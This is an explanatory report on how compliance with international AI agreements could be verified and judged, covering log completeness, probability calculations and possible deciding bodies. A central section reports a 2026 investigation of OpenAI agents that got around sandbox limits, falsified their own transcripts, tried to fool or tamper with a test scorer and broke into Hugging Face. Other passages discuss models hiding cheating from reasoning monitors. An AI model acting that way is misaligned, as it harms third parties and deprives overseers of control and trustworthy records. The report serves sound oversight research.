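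Inspectors could check the record of a computing job by re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance when one record in a thousand is false. If only one in a million is false, the same number of checks would give about a 0.3% chance. Hiding a long training run would probably take many false records, but hiding one productive session by a research agent might take very few.

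### Completeness

Zhao shows why no signature can establish that a log is complete. An agent could do only what its log records in one month, then do the same things plus something forbidden in the next and leave the forbidden act out of the log. The two logs would be identical and both would verify, so nobody could tell the months apart from the logs alone. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four.

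To support a claim of compliance, a state needs records that would have revealed any violation. An accuser needs much less, because one authentic entry recording a forbidden act can disprove the claim even if half the log is missing. But if the breach consists of acting without permission, the accuser also needs a complete list of permissions for that period.

Baker and colleagues divide unlogged work into undeclared jobs at known data centres and any work at undeclared data centres. At known sites, a chip could count the certificates it signs. If the count is 10,412 and the operator hands over 10,411 certificates, one is missing.

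Inspectors could also account for computing time. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of chip activity that a state would use to show it had too few chip-hours left over for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, providing 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors can confirm jobs that used 7.1 million. The unconfirmed 100,000 chip-hours, only 1.4% of the total, would be too little for a very large training run but enough to run almost 140 chips all month, which might support a good deal of work by research agents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal version of Scher and Thiergart's report, also suggests classifying jobs by their power draw and network traffic. That could help identify large training runs but would be less useful for small experiments.

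The logs of declared data centres cannot help inspectors find undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that any computing capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control, which requires detecting capacity outside the system. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to their destruction, but they would also have to find the chips that manufacturers sold before the agreement began. The paper adds that the amount of computing needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. More actors could then break an agreement, and each control would eventually stop working.

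To reduce dependence on any one method, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips, which could produce the signed certificates;
- network taps that record data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

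A state that corrupted its chips would still have to explain its power use and keep its staff quiet. But automated research could weaken the layers of verification that depend on people, because a project with fewer human researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers.

Strong checks in one place also do not compensate for weak ones elsewhere. A government that wants to cheat will look for the place where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would detect 99% of unlogged jobs in known data centres but only 40% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful violator is closer to 40%.

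A further difficulty is that some research results are small enough to smuggle out. Cankaya and colleagues' device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it would not directly stop the work. They estimate that a state could still smuggle out about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips by faking hardware failures. At that rate, a one-terabyte AI model would take more than 20 million years to leak. But 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of plain text, enough to report which of several training methods worked best.

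### From a true record to a prohibited purpose

Cankaya and colleagues separate checking whether a declaration is correct from judging whether the declared work is allowed. A false declaration may conceal something legal, such as a trade secret or a permitted military project, and an accurate one can describe a violation. Their device captures evidence for both stages but does not carry out either one.

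Investigators must also connect the record to the activity in dispute. The unlogged email in Zhao's example came from the agent's account, but a person might have used the same account, so the record did not establish who sent it. A certificate linking the exact AI model under suspicion to its training code and data would be much better evidence than a matching project name or date.

Purpose is harder to establish. An agent that makes training code run faster might be helping a banned research programme or a permitted weather model. Logs of its instructions could help show which, but a government that expects inspectors to read the logs can word the instructions to look innocent. Zhao notes that records of human approval can show that someone approved an action, but not what that person understood or intended.

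An agreement could reduce this problem by restricting something measurable, such as the computing time agents may use for training experiments without approval. Inspectors would then have less need to judge anyone's aims, just as the OPCW did not have to ask why someone had used sarin. But Baker and colleagues warn that technical limits may not capture the harm governments want to prevent. A small experiment with dangerous results would fall within a limit on computing time, while a large one with harmless results would exceed it.

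Even if the activity was clearly prohibited, the state might not have ordered it. South Korea said its scientists had enriched uranium without the government's knowledge, and a government could say the same about an AI company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they are well placed to notice. A report would point to the customer or company it names, while a failure to report could suggest that the provider or government was complicit. That failure is weaker evidence if the violation was hard to spot, since an honest provider could have missed it.

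### How far a log should change the verdict

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a log might change the probability of a violation. Suppose 5% of AI projects under an agreement break its rules. A suspicious pattern, such as agents repeatedly launching training experiments and rewriting the code after each result, appears in the logs of 60% of violating projects and 10% of permitted ones. The first figure is only 60% because many violators do their forbidden work on unlogged machines. Near-complete logging would raise it to 98%.

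The table applies these rates to 1,000 projects, of which 50 break the rules and 950 do not.

| What inspectors see | Violating projects | Permitted projects | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial logging, suspicious pattern | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Partial logging, clean log | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Near-complete logging, suspicious pattern | 49 | 95 | 34% |
| Near-complete logging, clean log | 1 | 855 | 0.12% |

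With partial logging, 125 projects show the pattern and 30 of them are violators, so the probability of a violation is 30/125, or 24%.

Near-complete logging raises that probability only to 34%. When the log is clean, it lowers the remaining chance of a violation from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 856. More complete logs therefore help clear a state far more than they help accuse one. A state that expects false accusations has a good reason to accept thorough logging, even if it dislikes the intrusion.

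An accuser would gain more from a pattern that rarely appears in permitted work. If inspectors could reduce the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the suspicious pattern would imply a 76% chance of a violation, even with partial logging. They would need a better understanding of permitted AI work to do this, and perhaps a more precise rule.

A 24% chance of a breach is too low to find one on the balance of probabilities, but high enough to justify questions. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown of some data centres.

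### Adding other evidence

Suppose the inspecting body asks about the pattern, and the state refuses to answer and gives no reason. If a violator is five times as likely as an innocent state to refuse in this way, the odds of a violation, which were 6 to 19 after the log, become 30 to 19, a probability of 61%.

Inspectors then examine the AI model that the project produced and find that its declared training code and data do not reproduce it. If this mismatch is 20 times as likely after a violation as without one, the odds of a violation rise to 600 to 19, or 97%. A match would have helped the accused. If 80% of violators and 4% of innocent projects would show a mismatch, which gives the same ratio of 20, a match would lower the probability of a violation from 61% to about 25%.

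The refusal counts as evidence only if the deciding body may draw conclusions from it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat non-cooperation as a sign of a violation or as a separate breach of procedure. The OPCW's investigators in Syria drew no inference from the government's refusal to cooperate. If the deciding body did the same, the log and the model inspection together would give 86%, not 97%.

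As with the evidence from Ltamenah, multiplying the ratios assumes that once investigators know whether a project broke the rules, seeing one piece of evidence doesn't change how likely the others are. A secret but permitted military project could violate that assumption, because it might both produce an unusual log and make the government unwilling to answer questions.

Suppose half of all violators refuse to answer, compared with 10% of permitted projects, which gives the ratio of 5. But 40% of permitted projects with the suspicious pattern refuse, because many of them are secret military work. For a project that has already shown the pattern, a refusal therefore has a ratio of only 1.25. It raises the probability of a violation from 24% to 28%, instead of to 61%, and the model inspection then raises it to 89%. The model inspection could lose value in the same way if the software fault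 that produced the strange log also made the training impossible to reproduce.

### Why the result is not a verdict

No treaty body states its standard of proof as a percentage. The OPCW's investigators required "reasonable grounds to believe", and the IAEA called the destroyed Syrian building "very likely" a reactor. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what an inspecting party might consider sufficient. The 97% in the calculation would meet that threshold, but the 61% would be enough only for a body that decides on the balance of probabilities.

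Governments that agree on a percentage as the standard of proof could still reach different verdicts from the same evidence if they start with different estimates of the chance of a violation. Given the same log, refusal and model inspection, a government that started at 1% would end at 86%, while one that started at 20% would end above 99%. If the threshold were 90%, only the second would find a violation. Rivals are likely to start far apart, and a signed log cannot show which starting estimate is right.

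The detection and false-alarm rates are easier to investigate. Zhao suggests planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. States could run similar exercises in each other's data centres before an agreement took effect, much as several countries rehearsed challenge inspections at their own sites. The results would be more reliable for cheating methods the testers had tried than for ones a government had invented in secret.

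## Reading agent logs for motive: the Hugging Face investigation of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three investigators used the records of AI agents to work out why some of the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a secret string called a flag, and an automated scorer checks the result. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack that reached parts of Hugging Face's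 production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

For an AI agent, a motive is the goal that best explains its behaviour, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two research groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Redwood published the same joint report, so its version is not independent confirmation.

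The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They agreed to answer seven questions, including what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The terms excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

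OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls during editing. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call a report independent on such terms. In a challenge inspection, by contrast, the OPCW's staff have the final say on changes to the report.

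### How complete were the records?

The investigators had two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected by searching for any agent that used the board.

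Using about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages on the board to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a probable author. With only one message untraced, we can be 95% confident that agents outside those transcripts wrote less than about 5% of all the messages. This is a practical version of the completeness test that a treaty would need, because it used one record to find gaps in another. But OpenAI supplied both records, and the search could have missed agents that never used the board.

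The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and nobody could read all the material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of a reader lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

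### Unsigned transcripts

Wijk and colleagues mention no cryptographic signature on the transcripts. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to contradict this. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from clock readings that agents had come across in their work. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

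By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, so they could have altered old messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

The only signatures they describe are the agents' own. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

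A signature from OpenAI would not have exposed entries that were already false when the system recorded them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. Agents had found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent noted in its chain of thought that the trick had worked, so its reasoning was more accurate than the record of its actions.

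### Did the agents want the answers?

The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing answers. Their account of how this came about has four steps:

1. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task.
2. From the research paper describing the test, they inferred that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flag alone would have been enough.
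3. Agents then looked for ways to fool this imagined check. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify their transcripts or tamper with the scoring. These projects took up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack.
4. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

The agents' actions are the strongest evidence for this account. An agent that wanted only the correct flag had no need to attack anyone. Some agents also risked failing their own task in order to learn about the scorer. They left behind small programs to report on the scoring process after their runs had ended, when the information could help only other agents.

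The evidence from the agents' reasoning is weaker. An AI reader examined the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and tagged every goal it found, and most agents had several.

| Goal in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
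| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI reader had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might look for a record of an earlier run because it contained a working solution or because it showed what the scorer would accept.

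For the same reason, the files the agents took don't settle which motive they had. The agents downloaded private files from a closely related test, which they might have done with either motive, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But one of the attack's main coordinators, the agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs for its "exact task", which sounds more like a search for a solution.

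An experiment could have distinguished between the explanations. If researchers had told similar agents that only the flag counted, and those agents had left Hugging Face alone, the scorer explanation would have been much stronger. The investigators could not try this with the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

The investigators stated no standard of proof and called their answers preliminary. The agents' conduct probably makes the scorer explanation more likely than not. The evidence falls short of "clear and convincing" because the classification was unchecked and there was no experiment.

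### Where the accounts differ

Early reports favoured the other explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described a break-in "to steal solutions".

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report. It states that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks, and calls the attack a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that often believed their task was impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. Both accounts can be true if "solving" includes getting a passing score by any means, but OpenAI's wording sounds more innocent. *The Hugging Face incident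 and the road ahead* (2026), a separate OpenAI post from the same day, is blunter and calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. This small difference does not affect the question of motive, but even investigators with access to the same company's records did not produce identical accounts.

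### How far to trust written reasoning

Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if a reader can learn from it what the model is doing and why. The reasoning in these transcripts was useful by that measure, because agents wrote openly that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the test's own target, and another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

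The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer would read the rest of the transcript but not their reasoning. A search for agents shaping their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the models have had little reason to make them look good. That would make the reasoning better evidence of motive, much as a private diary is often better evidence than a statement to the police.

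Missing reasoning is harder to interpret. The investigators searched for agents planning to deceive humans and found only a few weak examples, but they would have found the same if agents had kept such plans out of their reasoning. The AI readers searching for falsified transcripts also missed the agent that had founded the message board, which had falsified part of its own transcript. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, so assigning each a single motive would be more precise than the records allow.

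Models' written reasoning may become less revealing. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter explained that if developers reward models for finishing tasks and penalise any cheating that shows in their reasoning, the models may learn to cheat without writing it down. They thought it was too strong to claim that monitoring would stop making sense within a year. Another commenter worried that when many agents work together, the plan may not be visible in any single transcript.

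A treaty would give governments another reason to keep incriminating reasoning out of their agents' logs. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of innocent agents and 20% of violating agents produce reasoning with nothing suspicious in it. Clean reasoning then cuts the odds of a violation almost fivefold. If a government trains its agents to write harmless reasoning, and 95% of violating agents now produce clean reasoning too, clean reasoning no longer changes the odds. A written admission would still be strong evidence, because a government would have no reason to train its agents to incriminate it.

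### The company's purpose

A treaty verdict would concern the people who ran the agents, so even a reliable finding about the agents' motive would not settle the case. OpenAI's stated purpose was to measure what its models could do. The instructions support this, since they limited agents to the specified flaw. The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. The agents' goal also conflicted with OpenAI's, because a test cannot reliably measure what models can do if they can cheat on it.

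Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report gives the details. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but the response team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They closed the gaps they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the messages between agents.

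This evidence suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but not that it wanted the attack. A treaty could make failure to prevent a breach an offence in itself, as the Genocide Convention does. Investigators would then need records of alerts, staff messages and decisions to continue testing, few of which appear in the agents' transcripts.

A government could also hide its purpose by getting agents to do forbidden research without instructing them to. OpenAI trained its main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits probably contributed to the attack. A government could train agents in a similar way, give them a permitted task and let them go beyond it. The logs would contain lawful instructions and the agents' own reasons for exceeding them, as they would after a genuine accident.

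To tell an honest government from a complicit one, investigators would have to look at how the government trained the agents, whether the same thing had happened before, and what it did with the results. An honest government would stop the work, while a complicit one would use what the agents had found. The Hugging Face inquiry could not have answered the first two questions because its terms excluded training and wider patterns of behaviour.

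### A cooperative suspect

OpenAI had admitted its agents' role eight days before the investigators arrived, and Hugging Face's records supported the admission, so nobody had to prove who was responsible. When OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, so that decision did not depend on a finding about motive.

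No rival government was involved either. An accused state would have more to lose than OpenAI did, and its accuser might want a particular answer. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems. A state in OpenAI's position could have refused to provide more than the first 285 transcripts, or withheld the message board that showed how much was missing. After their first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. To explain less than a week of activity, they needed two more visits and additional records, which OpenAI was willing to provide.

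## Who would decide under an AI agreement

If a government accused of breaking an agreement on automated AI research refused to cooperate as OpenAI did, someone would still have to rule on the disputed log. States could leave that decision to a technical secretariat, a council of states, each government individually, a standing commission of the two main rivals, or a court.

### Five possible deciders

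The table shows a typical arrangement for each decider, though a treaty could change any of these details.

| Decider | Who sees the raw logs | Who can block a verdict | How the accused is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | Its own analysts | Its director, or governments that control its mandate | Comments on a draft report |
| Council of states | The inspecting staff, while members get a report | Enough members to deny the required majority | Speaks in the council, and may also vote |
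| Each state for itself | Each government, as far as the agreement or its spies allow | Nobody outside that government | Through diplomacy, or in public afterwards |
| Bilateral commission | Both delegations | Either party | Privately, as an equal |
| Court or arbitral panel | The judges, their experts and usually both sides' lawyers | A majority of the judges, or a state that never accepted the court's authority | Written and oral defence |

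A technical secretariat would understand the evidence best. Its analysts could re-run computing jobs, compare records, and apply the same tests to every country. Rivals would have to reveal their secrets to only one outside body. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) uses the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, as a guide for checking AI, but the IAEA's staff report to a Board that gives the verdict. If an AI secretariat gave the verdict itself, the people who gather the evidence and question the suspect would be judging their own work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a secretariat would probably also have to hire many analysts from the companies it inspects.

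A council of states has less expertise but more authority. The governments that vote for a finding would also have to impose any sanctions, which gives them a reason to consider the consequences first. But votes can follow alliances, as the IAEA Board's mild treatment of South Korea suggests. Under an AI agreement, the council's size would also be a problem. A large council could outvote the United States or China, which might keep both from joining, while a council of only those two could never find against either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a 2026 proposal for a US-Chinese pause, argues that any procedure acceptable to one of the two would tend to be unacceptable to the other. It also expresses doubt that either would let other nations cast the deciding vote.

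If states cannot agree on who decides, each will judge for itself. A government can then act as soon as it reaches a verdict, using intelligence it would never show to a council. Few governments would let others decide whether a rival was about to overtake them in a technology they consider vital to their security. But the accuser is then also the judge, and two governments can publish opposite verdicts on the same log without having to convince anyone else.

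Bilateral commissions come from the treaties that limited US and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) treats these separately from non-proliferation treaties and test bans. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed ambiguous conduct in private. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained there that shelters over US missile silos hid the work underneath from its satellites. The United States denied any breach but made the shelters much smaller in 1977. Neither side had to admit fault or lose a vote. This privacy would also suit AI logs, because each delegation could show the other sensitive records without publishing them.

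A two-party commission cannot rule when the parties disagree. The United States raised concerns about the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and Moscow did not admit the breach until 1989. Either party can also stop the discussion by staying away. In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the New START commission shortly before it was due to open in Cairo, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty. Third countries have no seat, even if a violation would harm them.

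A court would give the accused the fullest hearing. Both sides could answer each other's evidence, and the judges would have to give reasons and state who had to prove what. A court would probably be the slowest to decide. The Gambia brought its genocide case against Myanmar in November 2019 and received a judgment seven years later. Governments would also hesitate to show secret intelligence to the other side's lawyers.

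A judge might be more useful for approving searches than for ruling on violations. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants for suspected AI projects. Deciding whether suspicion justifies a search takes much less time and evidence than deciding whether a state broke an agreement.

### What AI proposals say about judging

The most detailed proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that favours halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

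Under the draft, an Executive Council decides by consensus. At first, its only members are the United States and China. A technical body collects declarations and monitoring data, but either Council member can veto that body's decisions. A state with a complaint notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to rule or to approve a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

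The draft's articles on the Council and on disputes don't bar the accused from voting, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Each could also block an inspection. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse the default, so an inspection can't go ahead unless both powers approve.

The draft sets no standard of proof for a finding or a reprimand. The closest it comes is its rule for "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A state may take these as a last resort if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, but the draft doesn't define "credible evidence". The acting state judges the evidence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Because the Council works by consensus, an attacking state with a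 seat could presumably veto any criticism of itself.

The draft also avoids the need to establish what the work was for, one of the hardest questions about logs. If AI development exceeds the draft's training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was aimed at superintelligence. An accuser would then need to prove only the size of the training run and the lack of permission. A reliable log could show the size, and permission would be easy to check because inspectors from both countries must approve every sizeable run in writing. But a company that exceeded a limit by mistake would fall under the same assumption, and the article that creates the assumption gives no way to rebut it.

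Under this draft, the United States and China receive everything the technical body collects, unfiltered. Under *Article IV* of a similar draft treaty, the inspecting agency instead keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and then gives all parties enough to judge for themselves. That protects secrets better, but if the agency missed a violation, other governments would have little chance of noticing it.

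Other proposals give much less detail about who would judge. Harack and colleagues, whose 2025 Oxford report examined whether states could verify AI agreements, are among those who treat verification as a matter between two actors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes it as showing one actor that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. That description leaves the judgement to the actor who wants reassurance. It includes no vote, no standard of proof and no third party to rule if that actor remains unconvinced.

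*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares existing agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls, including how they handled non-compliance. Its abstract lists lessons about enforcement and the balance of power between nations, but does not specify who would judge compliance with an AI agreement, what voting rule they would use or what standard of proof would apply.

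Scher's 2026 paper catalogues 28 ways to check limits on AI research, but deliberately leaves the design of the authority open, as a political question more than a technical one. Yet the technical methods can also involve legal judgements. In one of them, an AI system screens all the code at a high-risk organisation and might report that a program contains a new training algorithm, a factual finding, and therefore counts as restricted research, a legal conclusion. Such a report could be a good reason to open an inquiry, but if nobody reviewed it, the software would in effect be deciding the verdict.

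In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, which recommends a plan called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The United States and China would also each be able to destroy the other's computing capacity, but whichever did so would lose its own.

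Plan A's scenario includes a dispute in 2031 over promising results at a Chinese company. US regulators want to ban the technique behind them and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to a ban. In general, countries end up banning whatever a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe. National leaders therefore decide through their countries' power rather than a voting rule, and the account of the dispute mentions no standard of proof.

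*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that two countries able to cripple each other's economies would want a way to settle disputes before doing so. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the present situation. Both may be right, because leaders who could see each other's research would at least bargain with better information. But the dispute in the scenario is about what to ban. Bargaining would be harder if one side accused the other of breaking an existing ban, because any concession by the accused would look like an admission.

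Even with better technology, someone would still have to decide whether a party had complied. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed* that verification tools can let the United States and China pace automated AI development without naively trusting one another. Friedman replies to a similar claim in Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the parties must still trust the evidence standards and the bodies that resolve disputes. He is right about this, since a perfect log of an experiment does not settle whether the agreement allowed it.

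### Who judges AI developers now

The bodies that oversee AI developers today judge companies under domestic law or voluntary promises, and none rules on whether a state has complied with a treaty. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models by demanding documents and testing models. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to the preliminary findings and challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. This arrangement resembles a technical secretariat subject to court review, but companies have to accept EU law, while the United States and China would have to agree to be bound by such a body.

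Illinois also has an audit law for AI developers. Other checks depend on the companies' consent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. Such evaluators might see more raw records than a treaty inspector would, but only with the company's permission. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and has no legal force.

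The nearest equivalent between governments is the new dialogue between the United States and China. At their September 2026 summit, the two countries agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The channel is for warnings, and neither government has agreed to accept a ruling. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

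On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the US-China AI dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Regular meetings of this kind could eventually become a bilateral commission. But a working hotline for reporting accidents would not show that the two governments could settle an accusation, because a government that reports an accident is in a very different position from one that denies cheating.

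### One disputed log before a council and in a national report

Suppose, with invented numbers, an agreement bans automated research on AI training methods but permits weather modelling. A signed log from a declared data centre shows that 40 agents ran 6,000 short training experiments in three weeks and kept rewriting the training code. The government says they were improving a weather model. Everyone agrees that the log is genuine and that banned research is 21 times as likely as permitted work to produce such a log.

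The inspecting staff had put the chance of a violation at 10%, so the log raises their estimate to 70%. They report this to a council of 15 states, whose members all accept the figure. Six members think "more likely than not" is enough and vote for a finding. Five want 90% and abstain. Four are allies of the accused and vote against it.

If abstentions do not count, as on the IAEA Board, the council finds a violation by 6 votes to 4. If a finding needs two thirds of all members, as at the OPCW, the motion falls four votes short of the required ten. In a council of two that decides by consensus, the accused can veto the finding.

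Better evidence would change only some of these results. If inspectors' evidence raised the probability to 92%, the five abstainers would vote for the finding, and it would pass even under the two-thirds rule, by 11 votes to 4. In a council of two, the accused could still veto it.

The accusing government now considers the same log for an annual report like the US State Department's. Because it has long distrusted its rival, it started with a 20% estimate that the rival had committed a violation, and the log raises that estimate to 84%. If, like the State Department, it defines a violation without setting a standard of proof, officials could call this a violation, or only a "compliance concern" if the intelligence chief would not agree to more. They would not have to hear the accused first, and they could restrict exports the next day. A government friendly to the accused that started at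 2% would reach only 30%, and could publish a report that found no violation.

A failed council vote might hurt the accuser more than no vote. The accused could present it as an acquittal, much as Sudan's state news agency used the OPCW's lack of detailed information. If the council published the staff's estimate alongside the vote, readers could at least see whether members had doubted the evidence or had only failed to agree.

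### Separate thresholds for inquiry, finding and penalty

A council that can only convict or do nothing will often do nothing. An agreement could instead set a separate threshold for each step it might take, such as opening an inquiry or imposing a lasting penalty. If a false accusation does harm *F* and a missed violation does harm *M*, the probability of a violation needed to justify a step is *F* / (*F* + *M*). *F* is small for an inquiry and large for a lasting penalty, so the penalty requires stronger proof. The ratios in this table are invented.

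| Step | *F* compared with *M* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Pause the suspected work and preserve the logs | 1 to 3 | 25% |
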